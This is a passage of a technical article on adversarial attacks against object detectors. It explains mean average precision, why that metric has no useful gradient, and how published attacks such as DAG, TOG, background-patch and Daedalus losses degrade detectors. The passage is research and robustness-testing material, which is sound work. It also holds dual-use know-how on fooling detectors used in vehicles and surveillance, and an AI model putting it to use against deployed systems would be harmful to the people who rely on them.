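# Optimising mean average precision and other non-differentiable detection metrics in adversarial attacks

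## How detectors are scored and how they are attacked

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Researchers rate detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1, often given as a percentage. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects in a set of test images, draws its boxes more accurately and scores its correct detections above its mistakes. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the detector get it wrong. Researchers usually measure the damage by the drop in mAP over a set of attacked images. Most attacks find their changes by following a gradient, but mAP has no useful gradient, so these attacks can't minimise it directly. Researchers have proposed alternatives ranging from targeting the detector's own training loss to using searches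 that need no gradient.

### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector produces many candidates and then discards most of them. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a box (centre, width and height), an objectness score and a probability for each class. The objectness score estimates the probability that the box contains a real object of any kind. Many detectors lay grids of several resolutions over the image and use each cell to detect the objects centred in it. YOLO and SSD, two widely used families, predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network marks regions that probably contain something, and a second network adjusts and classifies them.

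Take a street photograph with one parked car. Suppose that three candidates lie on the car, with scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.70 for the class "car", and that a fourth lies on a hedge with a score of 0.08. The first filter is a score threshold; at 0.25, say, it removes the hedge. Three boxes for one car remain, and a second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), has to thin them out. NMS needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

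$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, and it falls quickly as two boxes move apart. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels shifts sideways by 20 pixels, the old and new boxes share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.667.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes NMS as working on one class at a time. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and then repeats the step on the remaining boxes. In the photograph, it keeps the 0.95 box and deletes the other two. Because NMS uses only scores and overlaps, it can also delete a correct box when two real cars are close together. Some newer detectors, such as DETR, do without NMS because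 their training pairs each object with a single prediction.

### From a list of boxes to a score

To score the final list, evaluators compare it with the ground truth, the boxes and labels provided by human annotators. Most work on attacks uses one of two datasets, Pascal VOC or COCO, each with its own scoring protocol. Pascal VOC comes from an annual competition that had twenty object classes and ended in 2012. COCO is a Microsoft dataset whose protocol is stricter about the placement of boxes.

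Everingham, Eslami and colleagues set out the VOC matching rule in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the organisers' retrospective. The evaluator processes detections from the highest score to the lowest. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with an object of its class that is not yet matched exceeds 0.5, and otherwise it is a false positive. Five detections of one object therefore count as one true positive and four false positives. An object that no detection matches is a false negative.

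COCO's procedure is similar, with details defined in the evaluation code by Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015). For each image and class, the code keeps at most the 100 highest-scoring detections. In descending order of score, it matches each detection to the unmatched ground-truth box that it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches the threshold. Matches are final, so a confident but badly placed box can be matched to an object that a less confident box fits better. After matching within each image, the code pools each class's detections from all images and sorts them by score, so the ranking and the final metric depend on the whole test set.

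From the ranked list the evaluator computes two quantities at every position $k$. Precision is the share of the first $k$ detections that are true positives. Recall is the share of all ground-truth objects that those $k$ detections have found. Suppose that a test set contains three objects of one class and that the detector returns five detections for it:

| Rank | Score | Outcome | Precision | Recall |
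|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | true positive | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | false positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | true positive | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | false positive | 3/5 | 3/3 |

A deployed detector has to commit itself to one score threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), a paper that proposes an alternative metric, mentions a video detector with a threshold of 0.8. At that setting only the first two rows would remain, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Average precision (AP) fixes no threshold and condenses the whole table into one number. In its simplest form it is the mean of the precision at each true positive. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection*, write this form in terms of ranks:

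$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\frac{\mathrm{rank}^{+}(i)}{\mathrm{rank}(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of positives, $\mathrm{rank}(i)$ is the position of detection $i$ in the whole list, and $\mathrm{rank}^{+}(i)$ is its position among the positives alone. For the five detections the terms are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1+1+\tfrac34}{3}=0.917.$$

The false positive at rank 3 lowers the third term by a quarter. The one at rank 5 has no effect, because no true positive comes after it. An object the detector misses still counts in the denominator and adds 0 to the sum.

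This is AP without interpolation. VOC and COCO both interpolate, replacing the precision at each recall level with the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. They do this to remove the small wiggles that minor changes in rank cause in the precision-recall curve. For example, with two objects and three detections ranked false, true, true, the precision is 1/2 at the first true positive and 2/3 at the second, so the plain mean is 0.583. Interpolation raises the first value to 2/3, and AP becomes 0.667.

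This does not raise the AP of the five-detection example, because its precision never rises from one true positive to the next. Its AP still depends slightly on where a protocol samples the curve. VOC first used eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Precision is 1 at seven of them and 3/4 at the other four, which gives an AP of 0.909. COCO uses 101 levels, which gives 0.916. From 2010 VOC used every data point, which gives 0.917 again; Everingham and colleagues explain that the eleven-point version was too crude to tell methods apart when AP was low. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* adds that interpolation is most troublesome for classes with very few examples, where a handful of points must represent the entire curve.

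Averaging AP over all classes gives mAP. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so tighter boxes score higher. Suppose the first two true positives in the example fit their objects almost perfectly, and the third is the box from earlier, which is 20 pixels out of place and has an IoU of 0.667. The third box counts as a true positive at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and as a false positive at the other six, where AP drops to 2/3. Without interpolation, the average over the ten thresholds is 0.767, even though the detector found all three objects.

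Sources use the terms AP and mAP inconsistently. COCO's wording, reproduced in *evaluation metrics for object detection and segmentation* (kharshit, 2019), makes no distinction between them and leaves the reader to infer which one a figure refers to. Nguyen and colleagues use AP for the average over classes at a single IoU threshold and mAP for the average over thresholds. Chow and colleagues follow the VOC usage and call the average over classes mAP. A reported mAP of 50% can therefore describe different detectors, depending on the protocol.

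### Looking for a harmful change

An attack starts from a clean image $x$, a long list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry for each pixel and colour channel. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of the same size and hands the detector $x'=x+\delta$. Without any restriction the task would be trivial, since a black rectangle contains no cars for anyone to find. The attacker therefore solves a constrained problem:

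$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $L$ is a function that grows as the detections get worse, $y$ is the ground truth, $\theta$ is the detector's weights and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm determines what the budget limits: the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$), the Euclidean length of the whole change ($L_2$) or the number of pixels that change ($L_0$). Chow and colleagues instead look for the smallest $\delta$ that produces a wrong detection, whereas the fixed-budget version looks for the worst detections possible within the budget. Some attacks allow changes of any size, but only within a small patch, which an attacker can print and stick onto a real object.

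If $L$ has a gradient, there is a simple way to begin. The gradient $g=\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the image. For a small perturbation the loss changes by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If no entry may move by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every entry moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

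The gain is then roughly $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. An image has hundreds of thousands of entries, so changes too small to notice in any one entry can add up to a large change in the loss. This single signed step is the fast gradient sign method.

The estimate holds only near the starting point, because the gradient itself changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Nguyen and colleagues name as a typical iterative attack, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each of them:

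$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\bigl[x'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x'_t}L(x'_t,y;\theta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget after every step. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each entry to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\epsilon=0.031$ and $\alpha=0.008$, an entry that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.524 after three upward steps. A fourth would bring it to 0.532, but the projection stops it at 0.531. The entry can still decrease if a later gradient changes sign. When the attacker wants a particular wrong output, the plus in the formula becomes a minus, and the steps lower the loss measured against that output.

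Chow and colleagues used this form for their own attack, TOG (targeted objectness gradient). With ten steps and a budget of 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, TOG reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector on the VOC test set from 83.43% to 0.56%, taking about one second per image. A drop in mAP is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's budget. In the same experiments, TOG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 2.64%, while another attack reduced it only to 18.07%, despite changing some pixels by as much as 0.343, eleven times TOG's limit. Chow and colleagues attribute part of that weaker result to resizing, because the other attack produced its images at a fixed low resolution. The attacks also differed in running time and in how many pixels they changed, so the results do not isolate the effect of each attack's objective.

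### What the attacker can see

PGD needs the gradient of the attacked detector, so the attacker must have the detector's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, usually boxes and confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues also count grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a detector's architecture but not its parameters.

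One way to attack a black-box detector is transfer, in which the attacker makes the perturbation on an accessible surrogate detector and hopes it also works on the target. Results vary widely. Chow and colleagues made images on one SSD detector and tried them on YOLOv3, where they lowered mAP from 83.43% to 56.87%, a large drop but much smaller than the white-box attack's, which reached 0.56%. Images made on Faster R-CNN barely affected the same SSD detector, lowering its mAP from 76.11% to 75.80%, even though both detectors are built on VGG16.

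The other way to attack a black-box detector is to query it, running trial images through it and adjusting the perturbation according to the output. In 2020, Chow and colleagues wrote that all attacks on deep detectors were white-box attacks and could reach a black-box detector only by transfer, but the 2024 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists several query-based attacks. The detector's owner may limit the number of queries, and each query adds to the risk that somebody notices the attack.

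### What counts as success

Attackers aim for different failures. A vanishing attack removes real objects from the detector's output, and a fabrication attack adds objects that are not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the boxes in place but changes their labels, so that a stop sign becomes an umbrella in one example from Chow and colleagues. In an untargeted attack any error counts as success, so the same method may erase two cats from one image and invent objects in the next. Nguyen and colleagues add attacks on speed, which produce so many boxes that NMS becomes slow. These can do harm even if every real object is still detected.

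Vanished, invented and mislabelled objects can all lower mAP. A vanished object lowers recall, and an invented one lowers precision at every true positive ranked below it. A mislabelled object does both, because its old class loses a true positive and its new class gains a false positive. Because mAP mixes these effects, papers often also report an attack success rate, the share of objects or images on which the attack reached its stated goal. For vanishing, Chow and colleagues count the objects detected in the clean image that no box covers in the attacked image. For fabrication, they count the images in which the number of detections increases. For mislabelling, they require a box in nearly the same place with exactly the label the attacker chose.

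Under these definitions, a fabrication attack succeeds on an image whether it adds one box or a hundred, and a vanishing attack gets no credit for an object whose box stays in place under a wrong label. All three rates compare against the detector's output on the clean image, whereas mAP compares against the ground truth, so an object that the detector missed from the start affects mAP but not the vanishing rate. Other papers use different definitions. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which a vanishing attack succeeds only when no box is left in the image. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if their definitions agree. Whether mAP itself measures harm well is a separate dispute.

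### Why researchers attack detectors

Detectors help steer autonomous vehicles, monitor public places and inspect safety-critical equipment. Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how a detector behaves when someone tampers with its input, or to how close its correct answers are to being wrong. Chow and colleagues present their attacks as a way to test detectors before they are deployed. Nguyen and colleagues rank detectors by their performance under attack and use the results to find where defences are missing, for example for small objects.

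Measured robustness is an upper bound on a detector's worst-case performance, because an attack may miss the most damaging perturbations. If the strongest attack tried so far leaves a detector with an mAP of 40%, a different perturbation of each image, within the same budget, might leave it with 5%. A weak attack therefore makes a fragile detector look safe, so defenders have as much reason as attackers to care about which objective an attack optimises. Published figures are a poor guide to choosing an objective because, as Nguyen and colleagues complain, papers differ in the detectors and datasets they use, the classes they attack and the number of queries they allow.

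## Why average precision has no useful gradient

A gradient attack needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the pixels to the number that the attacker wants to lower. The detector turns the image $x$ into candidate boxes, each with a score $s_j$ and coordinates $b_j$, and the evaluator turns those boxes into AP. The chain rule multiplies the two stages:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{AP}}{\partial x}=\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{AP}}{\partial s_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{AP}}{\partial b_j}\,\frac{\partial b_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

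Backpropagation supplies $\partial s_j/\partial x$ and $\partial b_j/\partial x$, but the derivatives of AP itself are zero for almost every image. PGD's update uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the image stays at its starting point.

Henderson and Ferrari (2016) ran into this problem in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, when they tried to train a detector on mAP instead of a classification loss. They describe mAP after NMS as piecewise constant, with sudden jumps between flat regions. Several operations in the pipeline cause this, and some are easier to work around than others.

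### Filters that keep or drop a box

The score cut-off is the simplest of these operations. In the street photograph from earlier, the cut-off is 0.25 and the candidate on the hedge scores 0.08. An attack could raise that score to 0.20 and the detector would return exactly the same list, because the box only appears once the score reaches 0.25. Similarly, lowering the car's score doesn't remove its box until the score drops below 0.25. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) studies attacks that make people vanish from street scenes, and measures how far a candidate is from the cut-off with the margin $\log s-\log\tau$, where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is the cut-off. The margin is positive when the score is above the cut-off. If the car's top score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the margin falls from 1.34 to 1.28, although the list of boxes does not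 change.

Whether NMS keeps a box depends on the scores of the boxes that overlap it. Suppose an attack lowers the score of the car's best box from 0.95 to 0.20. NMS then keeps the 0.88 box it would otherwise have deleted, so the detector still finds the car. Xu and colleagues call this detection regeneration. They count a person as removed only if no box matches that person after both the cut-off and NMS.

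The effect can also spread to boxes that do not overlap much. A detector might output three boxes, each 100 pixels wide and shifted 25 pixels to the right of the one before, with scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60. The outer two fit two people standing close together, and the middle one straddles them. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the outer pair 0.33, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps the first and third boxes and deletes the middle one. If the first score drops to 0.77, NMS keeps the middle box and deletes the other two. This change of 0.03 in one score lowers AP at VOC's threshold from 1 to 0.5, because one box can match only one of the two people. Henderson and Ferrari describe such cascades, and they had to ignore the long-distance ones to keep their method fast.

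An attacker can still compute a gradient through NMS by treating the choice of surviving boxes as fixed and following their scores, which vary smoothly with the image. Henderson and Ferrari point out that max-pooling layers work this way, since only the largest input receives a gradient. They reject the shortcut for NMS because it loses information about the deleted boxes. In the example with two people, the gradient would not reflect that the middle box is only 0.02 away from surviving instead.

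### Matching boxes to objects

When a box of 100 by 100 pixels slides $d$ pixels sideways off an object of the same size, the IoU is $(100-d)/(100+d)$, which falls with each further pixel. Comparing the IoU with a threshold removes this slope. Under VOC's rule, the box is a true positive at any shift up to 33 pixels and a false positive beyond that.

Averaging AP over COCO's ten IoU thresholds adds more steps, but the average is still flat between them. In the five-detection example, the third true positive was 20 pixels from its object, and the average AP was 0.767. The average stays the same if that box is anywhere between 17.7 and 21.2 pixels from its object. Just beyond 21.2 pixels, the box fails the 0.65 threshold and the average drops to 0.742.

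*Searching Parameterized AP Loss for Object Detection* (Tao, Li et al., 2021) includes box position in the formula for AP. One step function compares scores, and another switches a detection between positive and negative according to its overlap with the ground-truth box. The paper notes that earlier attempts to train on AP derived a gradient only for the scores and left the boxes to a separate loss. An attack built on such a gradient could move a box off its object only as a side effect.

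Each object can match only one box, and higher-scoring boxes are matched first, so changing the scores can change which box is matched. Suppose a detector without NMS returns two boxes for a single object, one with a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.92, the other with a score of 0.88 and an IoU of 0.62. The better box ranks first and matches the object at nine of COCO's ten thresholds, so the averaged AP is 0.9. If an attack raises the worse box's score to 0.91, that box takes the match at the three lowest thresholds, where AP stays at 1. At the next six, it fails to match but ranks above the box that does, which halves AP. The average falls to 0.6, although neither box has moved.

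### Sorting

Suppose now that the filters and the matching have done their work and that each detection has a fixed label, true or false. AP still depends on the scores, but only through their order. It averages the ratio of a true positive's rank among the positives, $\mathrm{rank}^{+}(i)$, to its rank in the whole list, $\mathrm{rank}(i)$, with 0 for each missed object. A rank can be written with step functions:

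$$\mathrm{rank}(i)=1+\sum_{j\ne i}H(s_j-s_i)$$

The unit step $H(t)$ is 1 when $t$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the sum counts the detections that score higher than detection $i$. For $\mathrm{rank}^{+}(i)$, the sum includes only the other true positives.

Ramzi, Thome and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval*, use the same formula for search engines that rank images by similarity, and they trace the missing gradient to $H$. Its derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. (Sources disagree about whether $H(0)$ is 0 or 1, but the choice matters only for tied scores.)

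Changing the score of the false positive at 0.60 affects AP only when it changes the detection's rank. AP is 1 when the score is below 0.50, 0.917 between 0.50 and 0.90, 0.806 between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.639 above 0.95. An attacker who starts at 0.60 therefore has to raise the score by 0.30 before AP changes. At exactly 0.90, however, a rise of 0.001 lowers AP by 0.111, which gives an estimated slope of −111. A rise of 0.0001 gives −1,111, and the estimate grows in magnitude without limit as the rise shrinks.

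| Change to the five detections | New order | AP | AP with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | true, true, false, true, false | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Halve every score | true, true, false, true, false | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Raise the 0.60 false positive to 0.92 | true, false, true, true, false | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| Raise it above 0.95 | false, true, true, true, false | 0.639 | 0.750 |
| Delete the 0.95 true positive | true, false, true, false | 0.556 | 0.556 |

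Halving every score leaves AP at 0.917, provided all five detections still pass the cut-off. But a product that displays only boxes scoring at least 0.5 would then show nothing, because the highest score would be 0.475. Any other change that preserves the order of the scores also leaves AP unchanged, however much it would matter to a user.

Many changes to the order of detections also leave AP unchanged. According to Henderson and Ferrari, AP changes only when a true and a false positive swap places, and interpolation cancels the effect of some of those swaps. Suppose there are five objects and the ranked detections are false, true, false and then four true. The highest precision is 5/7, at the end of the list, and interpolation applies it at every recall level, so AP is 0.714. If the second false positive moves ahead of the first true one, interpolated AP is still 0.714. Henderson and Ferrari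 replaced the missing derivatives with slopes measured to the nearest jump in AP, but only about 20% of the scores in their VOC 2007 experiments then received a gradient, whereas an ordinary classification loss gave one to every score.

The effect of one score on AP also depends on all the other scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *AP-Loss for Accurate One-Stage Object Detection*, stress that AP is not a sum of separate terms for each detector output, so the outputs cannot be optimised independently. They add that AP is not convex, and that gradient descent on smooth approximations easily ends in a local optimum. A smooth approximation therefore gives an attack a gradient to follow, but does not guarantee that following it produces the most harmful image.

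### A list that changes length

A derivative describes how an output responds to changes in a fixed set of inputs. During an attack, boxes enter and leave the final list of detections, and a box outside the list has no rank to change. Adding a box also affects AP very differently from removing one.

If no other candidate on the same object can replace the true positive at 0.95, lowering its score leaves AP at 0.917 until it falls below the false positive at 0.60, when AP drops to 0.806. AP drops again, to 0.756, when the score falls below 0.30. Below the cut-off of 0.25, the detection disappears and AP falls to 0.556, the largest of the three drops. In the original ranking, adding a false positive at 0.26 has no effect, because every true positive ranks above it. AP falls to 0.867 only when the new false positive's score passes 0.50.

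When computing AP, Tao and colleagues divide by the number of predictions matched to objects, whereas an evaluator divides by the number of objects. If an attacker applied the training formula to the final list, removing a true positive could therefore raise the computed AP. For example, if the true positive at 0.50 vanishes, the remaining two each have a precision of 1, so the training formula gives 2/2 = 1, up from 0.917. The real AP falls to 2/3, or 0.667, because there are still three objects in the denominator.

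### One image and the whole test set

*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, distinguishes perturbations made for a single image from universal ones, which apply the same change to many images. AP is an awkward target for single-image perturbations because it is computed from a ranking of detections across the entire test set.

Pooling detections across images can change AP, as an example with two images shows. Image A contains one object, and the detector returns a true positive with confidence 0.90 and a false positive with confidence 0.80. Image B also contains one object, which the detector finds with confidence 0.70. Each image has an AP of 1 by itself. In the pooled list, A's false positive ranks above B's true positive, so the precisions at the two true positives are 1 and 2/3, and AP is 0.833.

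An attack on A now raises the false positive's score to 0.95. A's own AP drops to 0.5, which lowers the mean per-image AP to 0.75, and pooled AP drops to 0.583. Both measures fall by 0.25, but the match is a coincidence of these scores. If B's detection had scored 0.97, the same attack would have lowered pooled AP by only 0.167, from 1 to 0.833, while the mean per-image AP would still have fallen by 0.25.

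The two measures can also differ in whether they show damage from an attack. Suppose the attacker halves both of A's original scores, to 0.45 and 0.40. A's own AP does not change. B's detection now ranks first, A's true positive second and the false positive last, so pooled AP rises from 0.833 to 1. Suppressing the confidence of every box in one image may therefore improve the detector's AP.

Ramzi and colleagues call the difference between the mean AP of separate batches and the AP of the whole set the decomposability gap. They bound it for the case where each batch is ranked perfectly. The gap is largest when the pooled ranking places all the results from one batch before any from the next. For ten images, each with one true positive ranked above nine false positives, their bound allows pooled AP to fall to 0.214 even though every image has an AP of 1. *Global Average Precision for Representation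 Learning* (2026) makes the same point about searches: the average over queries can be perfect even if every correct result for one query scores below every wrong result for another.

Images without objects also cause difficulty. If a class does not occur in an image, per-image AP is undefined for that class because the number of objects is zero, but a false detection there still enters the pooled ranking. Adding such an image, with one false box scored 0.95, to the original A and B lowers pooled AP from 0.833 to 0.5. Perturbing this image does not help an attack that maximises the damage to per-image AP.

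Pooling also changes how much each object affects the score. Everingham and colleagues count 10,129 people and 637 buses in VOC 2012's training and validation images. Because mAP gives every class the same weight, losing one bus would lower it about sixteen times as much as losing one person, if the two detections had equal precision and nothing else changed. An objective that counts lost objects in each image gives the bus and the person equal weight.

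In principle, an attacker could compute pooled AP and perturb all the images together, but each image's objective would then depend on the scores in every other image, which the attack is also changing. Approximating pooled AP with small batches takes less computation, but Henderson and Ferrari found in their training experiments that mAP over a batch of images is a biased estimate of mAP over the population and varies far more between batches than a classification loss does. Halving the batch size lowered mAP by 0.8 points, even though the detector trained on the same amount of data.

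### What a usable objective has to supply

A substitute for AP needs a slope on the flat parts, so that raising a false positive's score from 0.60 to 0.70 improves the attack objective even before the false positive outranks another detection. Replacing the unit step with a sigmoid or averaging AP over random noise provides this slope. Both methods require choosing how far to spread each jump. Henderson and Ferrari report that the flat regions of their function differed in width by several orders of magnitude, and that no single probe distance could suit them all.

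The substitute should also reward an attack for both missed objects and false detections. In the five-detection example, deleting the top true positive lowers AP by 0.361, and moving the false positive to the top lowers it by 0.278. Doing both lowers AP by 0.528, to 0.389. The margin used by Xu and colleagues has a slope everywhere, but it rewards only suppressing boxes on real people. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports the two kinds of error separately alongside mAP. Its patch made the detector miss 41.3% of the objects and produced 1.021 false positives per image. Such counts are easy to compute for a single image, but they don't determine how many false boxes should count as much as one missed object. In AP, the ranking determines this, and a substitute needs a weight or some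 other rule to do so.

The attacker still needs a loss that can be computed on one image without the others. For training, which has the opposite aim, Ramzi and colleagues add a loss that pushes every correct result above a fixed score and every wrong result below a lower one. If all batches meet both limits, the decomposability gap is zero. An attacker can reverse the limits, pushing true positives below a low score and false positives above a higher one in each image separately. If the attack meets both limits in every image, every false positive outranks every true positive in the pooled list, whatever order the attacker processed the images in.

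## The case for attacking the detector's own scores and losses

AP has no useful gradient, but the scores and box coordinates used to compute it do, and the detector's training losses are built from them. An attacker with white-box access can therefore compute the gradient of a score or loss with respect to the pixels, using one forward and one backward pass per step.

Such an attack can also minimise mAP without ever computing it. If no true positive survives, AP is 0 under any protocol. If $P$ true positives survive out of $N$ objects but $F$ false positives all rank above them, AP without interpolation is

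$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{F+k}$$

If a detector finds all three of the objects present, two false positives ranked above them reduce AP to 0.478, and thirty reduce it to 0.062. An attacker who lowers the scores of true boxes far enough, or raises those of false boxes far enough, gets the same result as one who optimises the ranking directly. All the attacks in this section work this way. The papers report mAP as an outcome, but none of the attacks optimises it.

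### Misclassifying every proposal

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced dense adversary generation (DAG) for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Each region proposal $t_n$ has a true class $l_n$, and DAG assigns it a wrong class $l'_n$. The assignment is a random reshuffling of the classes, drawn once per image, so every car in a photograph might get the target "sofa". DAG then lowers

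$$L=\sum_{n}\bigl[f_{l_n}(x',t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x',t_n)\bigr]$$

where $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ before softmax, the operation that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each step lowers the true class's score and raises the wrong one's.

The sum runs only over proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, which Xie and colleagues call the active target set. DAG scales the summed gradient so that the most affected entry of the image changes by half a brightness level out of 255, adds it to the image and repeats. It stops when the active target set is empty or after 150 steps. Against two of the detectors, it took 47 and 41 steps on average. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, but its changes are small. Chow and colleagues measured a largest change of 0.024, compared with 0.031 for TOG.

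This stopping rule ignores the ranking. Suppose a proposal on a car reaches raw scores of 4.0 for "bus", 3.9 for "car" and 1.0 for the background, with all other classes negligible. The proposal now counts as misclassified and leaves the active set, but softmax still gives "car" a probability of 0.46. Faster R-CNN implementations commonly list a box under every class that passes the cut-off, so the evaluator would still count the "car" box as a true positive. Whether AP falls depends on how many false "car" detections score above 0.46, and DAG does not check this.

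mAP collapsed all the same. On the 4,952 images of the VOC 2007 test set, DAG took four versions of Faster R-CNN from between 58.70% and 72.07% to between 1.95% and 5.92%. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The best of the four detectors then stayed at 71.97%.

### Reusing the training loss

DAG needs a region proposal network, so it can't directly attack single-pass detectors such as YOLO and SSD. TOG avoids this restriction by using the loss on which the detector was trained:

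$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{obj}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{bbox}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{class}}$$

The three parts of the loss penalise errors about whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. Training lowers their sum by changing the weights, whereas TOG keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. An untargeted attack raises the whole loss measured against the correct detections. To cause a specific failure, the attacker writes a false list of detections $\mathcal O^*$ and takes PGD steps that lower $\mathcal L^*(x',\mathcal O^*;\theta)$, a loss measured against that list.

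For a vanishing attack, $\mathcal O^*$ is empty and $\mathcal L^*$ is the objectness loss alone. A fabrication attack uses the same empty list but reverses the sign, which moves the image away from a prediction of no objects. A mislabelling attack uses the full loss, and its $\mathcal O^*$ lists the correct boxes with the attacker's labels.

The vanishing version shows why a training loss can be a good target. If the objectness loss is cross-entropy, as in YOLOv3, it becomes $-\sum_j\log(1-C_j)$ for an empty list of target objects, where $C_j$ is the objectness of candidate $j$. The derivative with respect to that candidate's raw score is $C_j$. This derivative is almost twelve times as large for a candidate at 0.95 as for one at 0.08, so the attack concentrates on the boxes most likely to reach the final list, even if the attacker doesn't know the confidence cut-off.

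Chow and colleagues also report that untargeted TOG lowered the mAP of an SSD detector from 79.83% to 0.74%. On Faster R-CNN, TOG reduced mAP to 2.64%, DAG to 3.56%, and RAP, which attacks the objectness scores and boxes of the region proposal network, to 4.78%. These results are within about two points of one another, although the three attacks have quite different objectives. The attacks differed more in running time, with TOG taking 1.68 seconds per image for ten steps and DAG taking 7.99 seconds for more than thirty. On a smaller YOLOv3 model, the vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling versions of TOG each brought the AP of every class close to zero.

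### Adding false detections

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors via Imperceptible Background Patches*, complained that earlier attacks had concentrated on suppressing true positives. Their own attack changes only a few small patches of background, outside every object. This can work because a detector's output at one place depends on a wide area around it. One loss term raises the score of a wrong class on each correct box, and another pushes the box out of position. The third, the false-positive class loss, is

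$$L_{\mathrm{fpc}}=-\sum_{j} r_j\,\log s_j^{c'}$$

Here $r_j$ is 1 for a candidate that overlaps no real object but overlaps a perturbed patch with an IoU above 0.1, and 0 for all others. The class $c'$ is the object class that already scores highest for that candidate. Lowering the loss raises these scores. The stated aim is to rank false detections above true ones.

On 2,000 COCO images, an SSD detector built on VGG16 had an mAP of 48.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The wrong-class term alone reduced it to 36.9%, the false-positive loss alone to 26.2%, and all three terms together to 24.5%. The false-positive loss reduced mAP more than the wrong-class term on all eight single-pass detectors in the study but on none of the five two-stage detectors, probably because their second stage can still reject a false proposal. Adding the other terms to the false-positive loss did not always strengthen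 the attack. A YOLOv3 model's mAP was 32.7% under the false-positive loss alone and 33.3% under all three terms.

Of the objectives so far, this one resembles AP most closely, but its gradient still weights score changes differently from AP. Suppose four background candidates each score 0.05. Raising them all to 0.20 lowers the loss by 5.55 but leaves AP unchanged, because none of them reaches the cut-off of 0.25. Raising the false positive in the five-detection example from 0.60 to 0.92 lowers the loss by only 0.43, but it lowers AP from 0.917 to 0.806.

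The same study includes a version of the attack that adds only false detections of people. It lowered the SSD detector's mAP from 48.3% to just 46.4%, and Li, Bian and colleagues concluded that a targeted attack is harder. The small drop is partly due to the metric, because mAP averages over COCO's 80 classes. "Person" contributes at most 1.25 points, so false detections of people can't lower mAP by more than that unless other classes suffer too.

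Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, found a supply of false positives in the boxes that NMS normally deletes. They propose three losses, each with a term that pushes the confidence of every box in the attacked class towards 1, so that the boxes pass the cut-off. To get them past NMS as well, one loss penalises the IoU of every pair of boxes. Another penalises large boxes and boxes whose centres lie close together, which shrinks and scatters them. YOLOv3 puts out 10,647 boxes, or up to 57 million pairs, so there is also a cheaper version that only shrinks:

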